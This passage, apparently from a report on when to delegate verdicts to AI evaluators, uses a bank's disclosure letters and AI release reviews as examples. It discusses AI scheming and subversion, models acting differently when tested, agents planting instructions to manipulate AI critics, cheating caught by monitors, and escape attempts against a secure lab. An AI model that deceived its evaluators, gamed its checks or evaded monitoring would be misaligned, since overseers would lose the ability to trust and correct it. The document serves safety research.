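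The team in the example also departs from its own table. Judging by the example's ratings, three of the six tasks get the tier in the table. One gets a lower tier, which the slow promotion rule could explain, and two get more AI involvement than the table allows. One of those two is a set of user documents, which the team puts in tier 2 although the nearest entry is tier 1. The documents then need significant revision, and the team moves the task down to tier 1. The scenario is invented and nobody has tested HAIF in the field, so the example doesn't show how often real teams would do the same. Bara describes the cycle counts and sampling rates as reasoned estimates that still need calibration.

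### Describing an arrangement and justifying it

The main objection to all these scales is that they describe arrangements but don't provide criteria for when each one is acceptable. "Level 7" fits both a judge that marks arithmetic homework and one that approves new AI models for release.

Some standards do set a condition for automating. Under a design standard from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, designers should automate a function only if this improves the system's performance without reducing people's involvement, awareness or performance in the task. That is reasonable for a control tower, but it would rule out almost all delegation to AI evaluators, since the purpose of delegating is to reduce people's involvement. It would forbid even ANSWER KEY, where delegation clearly saves money.

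Defenders of levels can reply that a level is the output of a decision based on the criteria, and was never meant to justify that decision. In HAIF, for example, the team rates the task before it looks up a tier. Parasuraman and colleagues likewise choose levels by evaluating their consequences.

The reply is right about what levels are for, but it assumes that designers can predict what a given level will do. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with fellow researcher David Kaber that existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The models treat people mainly as processors of information, and their predictions can differ from what happens in practice. If they are right, a bank could rate every criterion correctly, choose the recommended level and still get a bad result because its officers didn't behave as the model assumed.

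The bank can reduce this risk by testing the judge and the officers together, not only the judge. It could plant 200 deficient letters that the judge is known to pass, with officers required to approve each letter in one group of 100 and able only to veto letters in the other. Both groups should be reviewed under the normal workload and deadlines. If the officers stop 50 letters in the first group and 8 in the second, the bank can expect a move from level 5 to level 6 to let through about 42 more of every 100 deficient letters that the judge passes. It should hold back all 200 letters at the last step so that none reaches a customer.

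## Where the published lists of criteria disagree

Several published lists of criteria for delegating to AI only partly overlap. Most cover tasks in general, such as writing code or planning a trip, and can leave out things that matter for judgments.

### Three lists and their purposes

Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, wanted to explain which tasks people would like to hand to AI. They proposed four factors:

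- **Motivation:** whether the person enjoys the task, wants to master it or considers it valuable.
- **Difficulty:** how much effort, expertise, creativity and social skill it takes, and how confident she is that a person can do it.
- **Risk:** how easily the task could fail, how much harm that would do, and whether someone must answer for it.
- **Trust:** whether the AI seems able to do the task and to share her values, and whether she needs it to explain itself.

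A survey collected about 1,000 responses from US crowdworkers on 100 tasks. Half the respondents imagined doing the task themselves, and half imagined asking someone else to do it. Each rated one task and chose an arrangement from 1 (a person alone) to 4 (AI alone). No task averaged 3.5 or more, which would have indicated a preference for full automation. Average ratings for judgments were low: 1.4 for deciding a defendant's guilt on a jury, 1.8 for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, and 1.8 or 2.2 for hiring, depending on the version of the survey.

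Trust in the AI's ability had the strongest correlation with willingness to delegate (0.52 and 0.59 in the survey's two versions), which isn't surprising, since the two questions are nearly the same. No component of risk had a significant correlation once Lubars and Tan corrected for running 25 tests. But with about 500 responses per version, a correlation had to reach roughly 0.14 to be significant, and one for uncertainty fell just short at −0.135. The survey is therefore only weak evidence that people ignore risk.

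The respondents also answered years before ChatGPT existed, and their answers describe people's preferences rather than what works. The bank's customers might prefer an officer to read every letter even if she missed more than the judge did.

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero of Google DeepMind, is about networks where AI agents delegate tasks to each other and to people. It lists eleven task characteristics: complexity, criticality (how much harm failure would cause), uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, contextuality (how much background and sensitive information the task needs) and subjectivity. An agent would use them to divide a job, choose who does each part and decide how closely to monitor the work.

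Duration and cost matter little for a verdict that takes seconds and costs a cent. Reversibility matters, but it's easy to rate wrongly. The framework classes flagging a database entry as reversible and sending an external email as irreversible. If a mail system automatically sends every letter that a judge marks "pass", the verdict is as hard to undo as the email, even though marking the letter looks like flagging an entry. The list also omits volume, so someone who rates a single letter could overlook the harm from hundreds of similar mistakes.

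Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models how much human work remains as AI takes on larger jobs. The model depends mainly on novelty, the share of decisions on which the AI can't predict what the person wants. Liang adds verifiability, the degree to which software can check the result automatically, which gives four kinds of task:

| | Software can check it | Software can't check it |
|---|---|---|
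| Routine | AI works alone (a simple bug fix) | AI does the work and a person reviews it (a standard report) |
| Novel | A person specifies the goal and AI corrects itself (a new algorithm with tests) | A person specifies the goal and reviews the work (product strategy) |

Novelty is a useful criterion to add for verdicts. If the bank starts selling a new type of fund, the judge may not know which conflicts the bank considers material, even if it did well on the old funds. But the grid doesn't account for harm, so judging the tone of a newsletter would fall in the same cell as judging the wording of a conflict disclosure.

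Liang concludes that if any share of the decisions is novel, human effort grows in proportion to the size of the job, although better AI reduces the effort per decision. Liang acknowledges that this proportional growth follows almost directly from the assumptions, one of which is that people must inspect a fixed share of the output.

That assumption is doubtful for a steady stream of similar verdicts. About 600 checks that find no errors rule out an error rate above 0.5%, whether the bank sends 10,000 letters or 100,000. But if the bank wants to limit the *number* of wrong passes, Liang's conclusion holds, because ten times as many letters require an error rate ten times lower and therefore ten times as many checks.

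The table compares the three lists on the criteria that matter most for verdicts.

| Criterion | Lubars and Tan | *Intelligent AI Delegation* | Liang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | No | Yes | Yes, by software |
| Harm from an error | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reversibility | No | Yes | No |
| Subjectivity | No | Yes | Partly, through novelty |
| Pressure from the judged party | No | Only as a security threat | No |
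| Need for someone to be accountable | Yes | Outside the eleven characteristics | No |

### Is verifiability a property of the task or of the checker?

*Intelligent AI Delegation* treats verifiability as a property of the task, high for mathematical proofs and low for open-ended research. But it also requires whoever checks the finished work to have the right skills, tools and authority, and recommends an outside auditor when the delegator lacks them. Under that requirement, verifiability depends partly on who is checking, as it does in this report's definition.

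The ways of checking an answer can also change while the question stays the same. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) classifies research by how people can evaluate it rather than by the skills it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it isn't "conceptual research" in Carlsmith's sense because people could test it with experiments and mathematics. Carlsmith also notes that some theories about deceptive AI became testable only when models were capable enough to experiment on.

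Another of his examples suggests that the definition should include whoever produced the answer. A detective believes a detailed, consistent alibi partly because an ordinary suspect would struggle to invent one. The same alibi from a superintelligence would prove very little. Similarly, a clear explanation of fees is some evidence that a letter is honest, but it's weaker evidence if the agent has learned that such explanations get letters past the judge.

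A single rating for the task is still useful in a market where an agent must advertise a job before it knows who will check the work. The bank knows who its checkers are, so it can rate how verifiable the task is for them. It can also make the task more verifiable without changing the letters, for example by giving officers access to the payment records.

### Is subjectivity just low verifiability?

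*Intelligent AI Delegation* lists subjectivity separately from verifiability and defines it as the extent to which success depends on preference instead of fact. A task can be subjective or hard to verify without being both, although the bank may have no easy test in either case. For example, whether an adviser's sister manages a fund is a fact, but it may be hard to discover. The head of marketing's opinion of a new logo is purely a matter of preference, yet anyone can find it out by asking her.

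The two problems also need different remedies. Suppose two officers disagree about 12 of 100 letters. The bank gives them every relevant record and an hour per letter, and they settle 8. The judge would probably do better on letters like those 8 if it had the same records. On the other 4, the officers disagree about whether "material" means material to a typical customer or to the recipient. More records won't settle that, so someone at the bank has to choose one meaning.

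The choice may change later because, as Liang points out, people often discover what they want only when they see a result. A client who asks for an app that earns $100,000 a year may not realize that she objects to a legally dubious one until the AI proposes it. Similarly, an officer may have no view on whether a free holiday for an adviser is a material conflict until one comes up in a letter.

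*Intelligent AI Delegation* acknowledges that people can disagree about subjective work even under a precise rubric, and it suggests panels of human experts or AI agents to settle disputes. A panel's ruling can release a payment, but it doesn't establish which verdict was right. On a pure matter of preference, there may be no right verdict.

Subjectivity is therefore worth listing separately, because it helps the bank decide which remedy to try. In a weighted score, though, a task that is hard to check because it is subjective would lose points twice for one weakness. Subjectivity alone is also a poor reason for a veto, since a judge can apply the bank's reading of "material" once someone has chosen that reading.

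### Does pressure belong on the list?

None of the three lists includes pressure from the party being judged, and neither do the ratings in HAIF, the four-tier scheme. *Intelligent AI Delegation* discusses pressure only as a security threat. One of its examples is an agent that accepts a task with harmful intent, then hides instructions in its work to manipulate the AI critic that checks it.

A list of task characteristics can reasonably leave out pressure, because pressure depends on how the bank arranges the work. The bank can remove much of it by forbidding the agent to rewrite rejected letters. Many tasks, such as sorting holiday photographs, also have no opponent.

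A verdict is different because it always concerns someone's work, and whoever produced it may benefit from a pass. The security approach also misses milder pressure, such as an agent rewriting each letter until a version passes. A security team would find no attack, but in the earlier example, allowing three tries raised wrong passes from 30 to 77 a month.

Carlsmith treats possible sabotage as a reason to demand more from all the other evidence. A manager's review may catch a programmer's honest bugs but miss deliberate ones, so the manager needs either a stricter review or good evidence about the programmer's intentions. Carlsmith adds that physicists and biologists have generally not had to evaluate research under heavy sabotage, so their success is limited evidence that similar methods would work against a hostile AI.

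His approach fits the hybrid rule. With that rule, the bank uses the judge's error rate measured under the pressure the judge will face, and doesn't average in a separate score for pressure. The form should still have a separate line for pressure, because otherwise staff may use an error rate from a test in which the agent couldn't retry.

### What to do when a verdict is hard to check

The sources also disagree about what to do when results are hard to verify, partly because they cover different kinds of work. Agents in a market need to know when to release a payment, so *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends dividing the work until someone can check every part. Carlsmith writes about AI systems that do safety research, some of which nobody can test in time, so he also considers how a system came to produce its answer. Most people in the survey by Lubars and Tan wanted a person to stay in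 charge.

#### Splitting the judgment

*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes "contract-first decomposition", in which an agent may delegate a task only if there is a precise way to verify the result. If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the agent splits the task until each part matches an available check, such as an automated test or a formal proof. The agent can give some parts to people. *DelegateEval* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for evaluating platforms that host personal AI agents, builds on the same principle.

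For DISCLOSURE, the bank might split the question of whether a letter is acceptable into four:

1. Did the letter go out within three business days?
2. Does it name every commission in the payment records?
3. Does it name every fund manager whom the adviser has declared as a relative?
4. Would an ordinary customer understand how the bank and the adviser benefit?

Programs can handle most of questions 1 to 3, but question 4 is harder to split. A program could measure sentence length, jargon and how early the disclosure appears, but that would replace the bank's question with easier ones. For example, a letter could state a 2% commission in a short, plain sentence on the first page, then add that the bank "has no interest in which fund you choose". It would pass all three measurements and still mislead the customer.

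Suppose 160 of the month's 200 deficient letters have a fault that appears in a single part, and the other 40 mislead only as a whole. Perfect checks of the parts would catch the 160 but pass all 40, while the current judge, which reads whole letters, wrongly passes only 30. The bank should run the checks on the parts and then have the judge read each remaining letter in full. At its current miss rate of 15%, the judge would pass 6 of the 40. Letters that mislead as a whole are probably harder to catch, but even if the judge missed half of them, only 20 would get through.

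Parts can also combine in ways nobody planned for. If the bank requires disclosure of any commission above $50, three commissions of $40 on the same fund are all exempt, though they total $120. The bank can add a check on the total once someone thinks of it. But a letter with ten relevant facts has 45 pairs of facts and 120 groups of three, and nobody will add a check for every combination. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes a deliberate version, in which someone splits a harmful project into sub-tasks that each look harmless.

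Even a letter is only one part of the agent's work. Suppose every letter adequately discloses its commission, but the agent recommends the highest-commission fund to 90% of customers. A judge that reads the letters one at a time could correctly pass all of them. A program could easily count the recommendations, but only if someone thought to check for a pattern. Li and colleagues likewise warn that completing a task doesn't show that the agent handled the work well.

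Passing several checks may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because the checks may miss the same errors. Similar judges add little to one another's verdicts for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues point out that research results often share assumptions and methods, and that the AI agents producing them may share weights. In DISCLOSURE, a program and a judge that both rely on the payment records will miss any unrecorded payment.

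Some judgments may be impossible to make by dividing the work into many small tasks. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of ordinary crowdworkers could evaluate new string theory research this way. Each worker might check a line of algebra correctly without anyone understanding whether the argument made sense.

#### Trusting the process

A reader can assess a string theory textbook by studying its claims (output-focused evaluation) or by considering its authors' reputations and the peer review (process-focused evaluation). Carlsmith, who gives this example, points out that most real evaluations combine the two.

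He sees process-focused evaluation for AI as a question about generalization, namely how a model that does well on work people can check will do on work they can't. One method is to train a model on problems of difficulty 1 and test it on problems of difficulty 2, which gives evidence about difficulty 3, where nobody can check the answers. Researchers can also look inside the model for signs of what it is trying to do.

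The bank could adapt this method to its judge. Suppose an officer can check an ordinary letter in six minutes and a letter about a complicated fund in an hour, but no officer can reliably judge letters about the most complicated funds. The bank refines the judge's instructions using only ordinary letters. It then tests the judge on 100 deficient letters about complicated funds, planting some if necessary. If the judge catches 85% of deficient ordinary letters and 80% of these, it probably won't do much worse on letters about the most complicated funds. If it catches only 40% of the 100, the bank shouldn't let it decide letters about the most complicated funds.

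This reasoning fails when the cases nobody can check differ from the others in more than difficulty. The judge's success with complicated fees is almost no evidence that it will notice a family tie that appears in no record, because that would take information the judge doesn't have rather than more skill.

Process-focused evidence can also fail if a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Carlsmith concludes that when deliberate deception could defeat this evidence, output-focused checks have to compensate. That doesn't help the bank much, because it turned to the process only when it couldn't check the output. The bank's judge may have no reason to deceive anyone, but the letter-writing agent benefits from passing. If the agent writes simpler letters whenever it detects a test, the judge's results will look too good.

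#### Keeping a person in charge

For tasks that are hard to verify, *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends either a highly trusted agent or expensive, labor-intensive oversight. For highly subjective tasks, it recommends having a person specify what counts as good. In Lubars and Tan's survey, respondents most often chose to have a person lead and the AI assist.

In DISCLOSURE, having officers decide every letter costs about $50,000 a month and reduces wrong passes from 30 to 20. But an officer often faces the same difficulty as the judge. Neither can find a family tie that appears in no record, and if nobody can tell whether the judge is right about the most complicated funds, the same is true of the officer. On such letters, her signature would give customers someone to blame without making the letters better. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns against this arrangement, known as a "moral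 crumple zone", in which a person without real control is there mainly to absorb liability.

A person adds more by setting a standard than by applying it to every letter. When an officer decides that a free holiday counts as a material conflict, she commits the bank to a rule that customers and regulators can hold it to, rather than reporting a fact that the judge missed.

There may also be judgments that a person should make even if an AI would be right more often. Lubars and Tan note that some tasks arguably shouldn't be automated for reasons other than capability. A defendant may have a right to the verdict of a human jury, and a more accurate model wouldn't satisfy that right. Checking whether a verdict is correct, or measuring the harm from a wrong one, can't establish whether such a right exists. If a regulator required a named officer to approve certain letters, the bank would have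 to keep that officer in charge of them however well its AI evaluator performed.

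## A hard case: judging whether another AI is safe

All four criteria count against delegating the decision to release a model to an AI evaluator. Nobody can check beforehand how the model will behave, and a developer can't take back published weights. The developer wants the model to pass, and the evaluator may make the same mistakes it is looking for.

The pressure to delegate comes from the amount of evidence. Suppose the file for one release contains 1,600 experiments and a reviewer needs two hours to examine each. The review would take 3,200 hours, or a month for 20 people. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports pay of $150 an hour for human researchers and puts the cost of an AI researcher at about $4 an hour. At those rates, the review would cost $480,000 with people and about $12,800 with an AI that worked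 at the same speed.

Some developers now organize this evidence into a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from older safety-critical industries.

### How an honest process could approve a dangerous model

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which today's AI agents do much of the research needed to assess the next model, which then helps to assess its successor. They assume that the agents aren't "scheming", meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective, so deliberate sabotage plays no part. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

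1. The aim is an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model isn't scheming. It has to show a low risk, and it has to be calibrated, so that about 1% of the models rated at 1% risk turn out to be scheming.
2. Producing the estimate involves fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed.
3. The assessment will therefore contain errors that reviewers don't notice, whether people did the work or AI agents trained on human feedback did.
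4. Those errors will probably be harder to find if AI agents did the research.
5. In most fields, later experiments or failures in use expose such errors. Here, the event that exposes one could be the release of a dangerous model, which makes the task unsafe to verify.
6. So the agents have to do these tasks reliably the first time. Training them on human approval can't ensure this, because people approve of errors they don't notice.

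The history of science gives mixed support to the claim that people judge research badly. Whole fields have believed false things, but physicists gave up the aether after experiments and a better theory. The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 5. If developers could release models gradually and learn from small failures, they would discover many errors in time. Bowkis and colleagues claim only that the plan *could* produce a catastrophically misleading assessment, and don't estimate how likely that is.

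They consider two of the fuzzy tasks particularly important. One is measuring what you care about. Suppose a developer tests a model's honesty in 500 invented conversations and it never lies. By the rule of three, it lies in fewer than about 0.6% of conversations *of that kind*. Further calculation on the 500 conversations can't settle what this implies about a year of real use, in which the model has access to email and may know that nobody is testing it, so somebody still has to judge that.

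Some evidence suggests that the gap matters. When Chen and colleagues had AI agents train models against a single safety benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. Training against several benchmarks at once worked much better.

### Adding up evidence that shares a flaw

The other important task is combining correlated evidence. Suppose a developer runs three tests, each of which misses a dangerous model 10% of the time. All three will miss a dangerous model 0.1% of the time if their misses are independent, but 10% of the time if they always miss the same models.

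The table adds a case between the two, with a 5% chance that the tests share a flaw that makes them all miss. Each test still misses 10% of the time overall. The figures in the third column hold if the developer initially put the chance of danger at 20% and safe models always pass.

| Relationship between the tests | All three miss a dangerous model | Chance of danger after three passes | Ten such tests all miss |
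|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% | 0.025% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 5% chance of a shared flaw | 5% | 1.2% | 5% |
| Fully correlated | 10% | 2.4% | 10% |

If the developer accepts at most a 1% chance of danger, it will release the model in the first case and hold it back in the other two, even though the test results are identical. Running seven more tests of the same kind barely helps if they share the flaw, so a large amount of evidence can justify much less confidence than it seems to.

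The claims in a safety case can be related in this way. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, meaning a model's covert work against its developer:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
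2. Strong tests don't elicit it.
3. Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

If a model can plan subversion without the plan appearing in its written reasoning, claim 4 is false. The evidence for claims 2 and 3 is also weaker, because testers and monitors partly rely on that reasoning to notice an attempt. Someone who counted the claims as separate evidence would therefore be overconfident. Apollo was right to assess detectability explicitly, because this lets readers see the assumption the claims share.

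Bowkis and colleagues point out that evidence can also be correlated because human reviewers share biases or because it depends on a shared theory. They imagine ten papers that rely on the same theory of how models behave. Each paper may be correct given the theory, but all ten could mislead if the theory is wrong.

Comparing pieces of evidence two at a time can overlook a dependency among them. Suppose one test misses a danger when a coin lands heads, another misses it when a second coin lands heads, and a third misses it when the two coins match. Each test misses the danger half the time, and any two tests are independent. But all three miss it together a quarter of the time, twice as often as three independent tests would.

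One possible shortcut is to have an AI pick a few decisive results, so that people have fewer relationships to consider. Bowkis and colleagues object that the developer then has to trust the AI's judgment about which results matter, and that judgment is also fuzzy.

### Why AI research may hide its errors better

Human research contains correlated errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that the errors in AI research will be harder to find:

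1. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain are mostly ones that people miss.
2. Agents make alien mistakes, which reviewers don't think to look for. An agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the tested model that it is a test.
3. Agents with the same weights and training produce more closely correlated research than separate human teams do.
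4. Agents produce more research, which leaves reviewers less time per result and creates more relationships between results.
5. Some solutions may rely on arguments that people can't follow.

The evidence for these reasons varies. Several studies, described in the discussion of adversarial pressure, have measured correlated errors between models, and the problem of volume follows from simple arithmetic. Arguments beyond human understanding are mainly a worry about future systems. Alien mistakes could become easier to catch with experience, but only the kinds that somebody has already found. For example, once somebody has seen the problem, a program can search every file name for the word "scheming".

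### The case for optimism

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) argues that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". Leike, who works at Anthropic, had worried that training models to act as agents would make them deceptive. By his account, Anthropic's models instead became much better aligned over six months in 2025, and simple interventions were very effective. For example, the company added training data to reduce harmful behavior by agents, and the measured rate of that behavior fell to essentially zero.

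He also thinks the goal is easier than it sounds. People need a model that is about as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, so they don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. Since the model's work would be at a human level, researchers could read and understand it.

This is a reasonable reply to the worry about incomprehensible arguments, at least for the first such model, but it is a weaker reply to the worry about shared errors. A commenter on the essay argued that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas a few closely related models might all make the same ones. Leike answered that people will keep evaluating the important results for some time and can adjust the agents' instructions when they notice a pattern, but such adjustments only help with patterns people can notice. He also concedes that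 Anthropic has made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite working on them for much of 2025.

Leike's main evidence depends on an AI evaluator. In automated auditing, one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving, and a separate model judges the transcript. Leike calls the method very imperfect but the best available measure, and notes that fixed tests and users' impressions agree with its results. This agreement makes the trend more believable, but it doesn't show that a model scoring near zero poses almost no risk.

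The trend has not been smooth, either. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, internal tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more willing to exceed its instructions. The tests detected these problems before release, which supports Leike's view that developers can measure some kinds of misalignment. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) is more cautious, arguing that alignment is improving but too slowly for the rising stakes.

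Carlsmith's optimism is about empirical alignment research. He expects it to be easier to automate safely than conceptual research, where people can only evaluate an argument by thinking about it. One reason is that experiments on AI models are fast and researchers can alter a model almost at will. Automated empirical research could then help people find better ways to evaluate conceptual research.

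A safety case is partly conceptual because it concerns a situation in which nobody wants to test safety by risking failure. Carlsmith replies that engineers make such judgments about rockets and nuclear plants from a rich empirical understanding, without any special philosophy. This comparison gives some reason to hope that experiments can eventually support similar judgments about AI. But engineers gained some of their understanding from rockets that exploded and reactors that melted down, and a developer may not be able to learn from a comparable failure of a much more capable AI.

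### Ten alignment failures, and who judged the results

The study by Chen and colleagues, published in August 2026, is the strongest recent evidence that AI agents can do useful alignment research. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train small open models out of ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked in parallel on each kind for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them, training for about 30 minutes per attempt.

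The score for each benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that improves from 0.60 to 0.90 closes 75% of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this percentage across three to five benchmarks. This measure works partly as a veto, because a zero on any benchmark makes the whole score zero. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, its geometric mean is zero, while its ordinary average is 60%.

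According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also worked on a benchmark the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven failures for which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the best AI method beat the best human one. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas and the winning AI method was the best of about 150 noisy attempts.

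Several different judges were responsible for these results:

| Task | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing and validating the benchmarks | People, who read about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each |
| Scoring the benchmarks | Fixed rules or AI judges, depending on the benchmark |
| Approving each method's code before training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Confirming suspected cheating | Claude Opus 4.8 |
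| Auditing the trained models in open-ended conversations | Claude Sonnet 4.6, as both auditor and judge |

The human check of the benchmarks was useful but small. Finding no errors in 25 labels would rule out only an error rate above about 11%. Random label errors would mostly make the scores noisier, though, since the agents never saw the test questions and couldn't exploit particular mistakes.

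Claude models did the research and made nearly all the other judgments. The monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. That count omits any trick that one copy of Opus 4.8 would use and another would overlook. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitors caught most of the cheating, because the model's misbehavior still tends to appear in its reasoning. A stronger check would be to have people plant cheating attempts in some transcripts and see how many the monitors find.

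The check for side effects has a clearer weakness. A method failed if the trained model did significantly worse on any of three capability tests. But a method could lower the score on one of these, a 200-prompt version of the instruction-following test IFEval, by roughly 11 to 13 percentage points and still pass. All ten winning methods lowered the IFEval score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

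No single fall was statistically significant, but all ten scores fell, which is hard to attribute to chance. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, and the results were independent, all ten would fall about once in 1,000 times. The ten methods used only five base models, and methods tested on the same model share its baseline score, so the figure could be closer to 1 in 32. Either way, the results together suggest that the methods lower scores, an effect that testing each method separately did not detect.

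Chen and colleagues report the falls openly and say that the test can rule out a collapse but not a decline. Anthropic writes in its summary that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". The summary includes a warning about capabilities that nobody measured, but this doesn't cover instruction following, which Chen and colleagues did measure. A release committee that read only the summary would miss the problem.

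In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the model trained on this data closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. However, Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the score on the same kind of audit that produced the 65%, so the comparison probably makes its result look better than it is. Chen and colleagues did reject methods that made the model better at recognizing tests or more likely to refuse harmless requests.

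The study doesn't refute Bowkis and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues don't claim it does. People had already decided which failures to study and which benchmarks would define success, so the agents worked on the crisp part of the problem. The hidden benchmarks also tested the same mechanism as the visible ones, so they don't show whether a fix works on other mechanisms. For example, a fix that stops a model from lying under pressure may not stop it from lying when told to. An earlier version of the study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title drops "Reliably" and adds "Well-characterized", and it fairly describes what the experiments support.

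### What developers do in practice

Anthropic used its own models to estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of its research. This figure matters for RELEASE because a developer's case may depend on how far AI has already automated its research. Staff could check the figure by rating 100 randomly chosen pieces of work without seeing the models' ratings, which would give an estimate accurate to within about nine percentage points.

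Relying on staff has problems too. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from staff surveys. METR also found that Anthropic's overall argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. More accurate survey answers wouldn't have fixed this, because someone had to notice what the argument left out.

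OpenAI now asks for evidence earlier, before training continues. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in August the company held back its largest planned training run while it gathered more evidence of alignment. In September it proposed how to make a safety case for training a new model. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it was using safety cases and requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a board committee may oversee them.

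However, OpenAI delegates much of the detection to automated monitors. Help Net Security reports that they inspect models' activity during training and send likely breaches of critical security boundaries to staff. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity, so the default for an unresolved alert is caution.

The company also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its secure research environment. People can easily confirm an escape, but a failed attempt proves little. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI restarted training on October 1 after adding safeguards. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

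### Which parts of the decision to delegate

The release decision contains several judgments, and some are much better suited to an AI evaluator than others.

| Part of the decision | Delegate now? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for misbehavior and escape routes | Yes | People can confirm whatever the AI finds |
| Improving scores on benchmarks that people chose | Yes, with hidden tests | Success has a definition that the agents can't change |
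| Raising alarms during training and use | Yes | A mistaken pause is reversible |
| Finding claims in the safety case that contradict the data | Yes | The AI can quote both passages |
| Judging whether the tests represent real use | Not yet | No reference answer exists before release |
| Estimating how far the evidence shares flaws | Not yet | The evaluator may share them too |
| Concluding that the model is safe enough | Not yet | It depends on both of the judgments above |
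| Deciding how much risk to accept | No | People have to answer for the choice, whatever the AI's accuracy |

An AI evaluator can therefore be given the power to delay a release but not to approve one. Suppose it wrongly objects to one safe model in five, and each objection takes two weeks to investigate. With three safe releases a year, wrong objections would cause an average of a little over a week of delay per year. A wrong approval could do far more harm, and it might be impossible to undo.

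This arrangement works only if people don't treat the evaluator's silence as approval. If a committee gets used to releasing every model the evaluator doesn't object to, the evaluator is in effect making the decision. The committee could guard against this by writing down its own reasons for release before it learns whether the evaluator objected.

Some of the "not yet" entries could change. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two methods described earlier, generalizing from easier tasks and splitting a judgment into parts. In one version of splitting, two AIs debate a claim and a person judges a single disputed step. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some parts would still be fuzzy, and that existing methods can't properly recombine correlated probabilities.

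They also suggest ways to measure progress. Researchers could give agents the notes and code from projects whose results came out after the agents' training data ends, then see how well the agents continue the work. They could also test whether AI help brings non-specialists closer to the right answers on questions that only specialists can answer. A developer could try a candidate evaluator on 100 such cases in a few weeks, instead of waiting 33 years for 100 releases. Good results would justify giving the evaluator's opinion more weight, but the tests would cover only questions that people had already answered.
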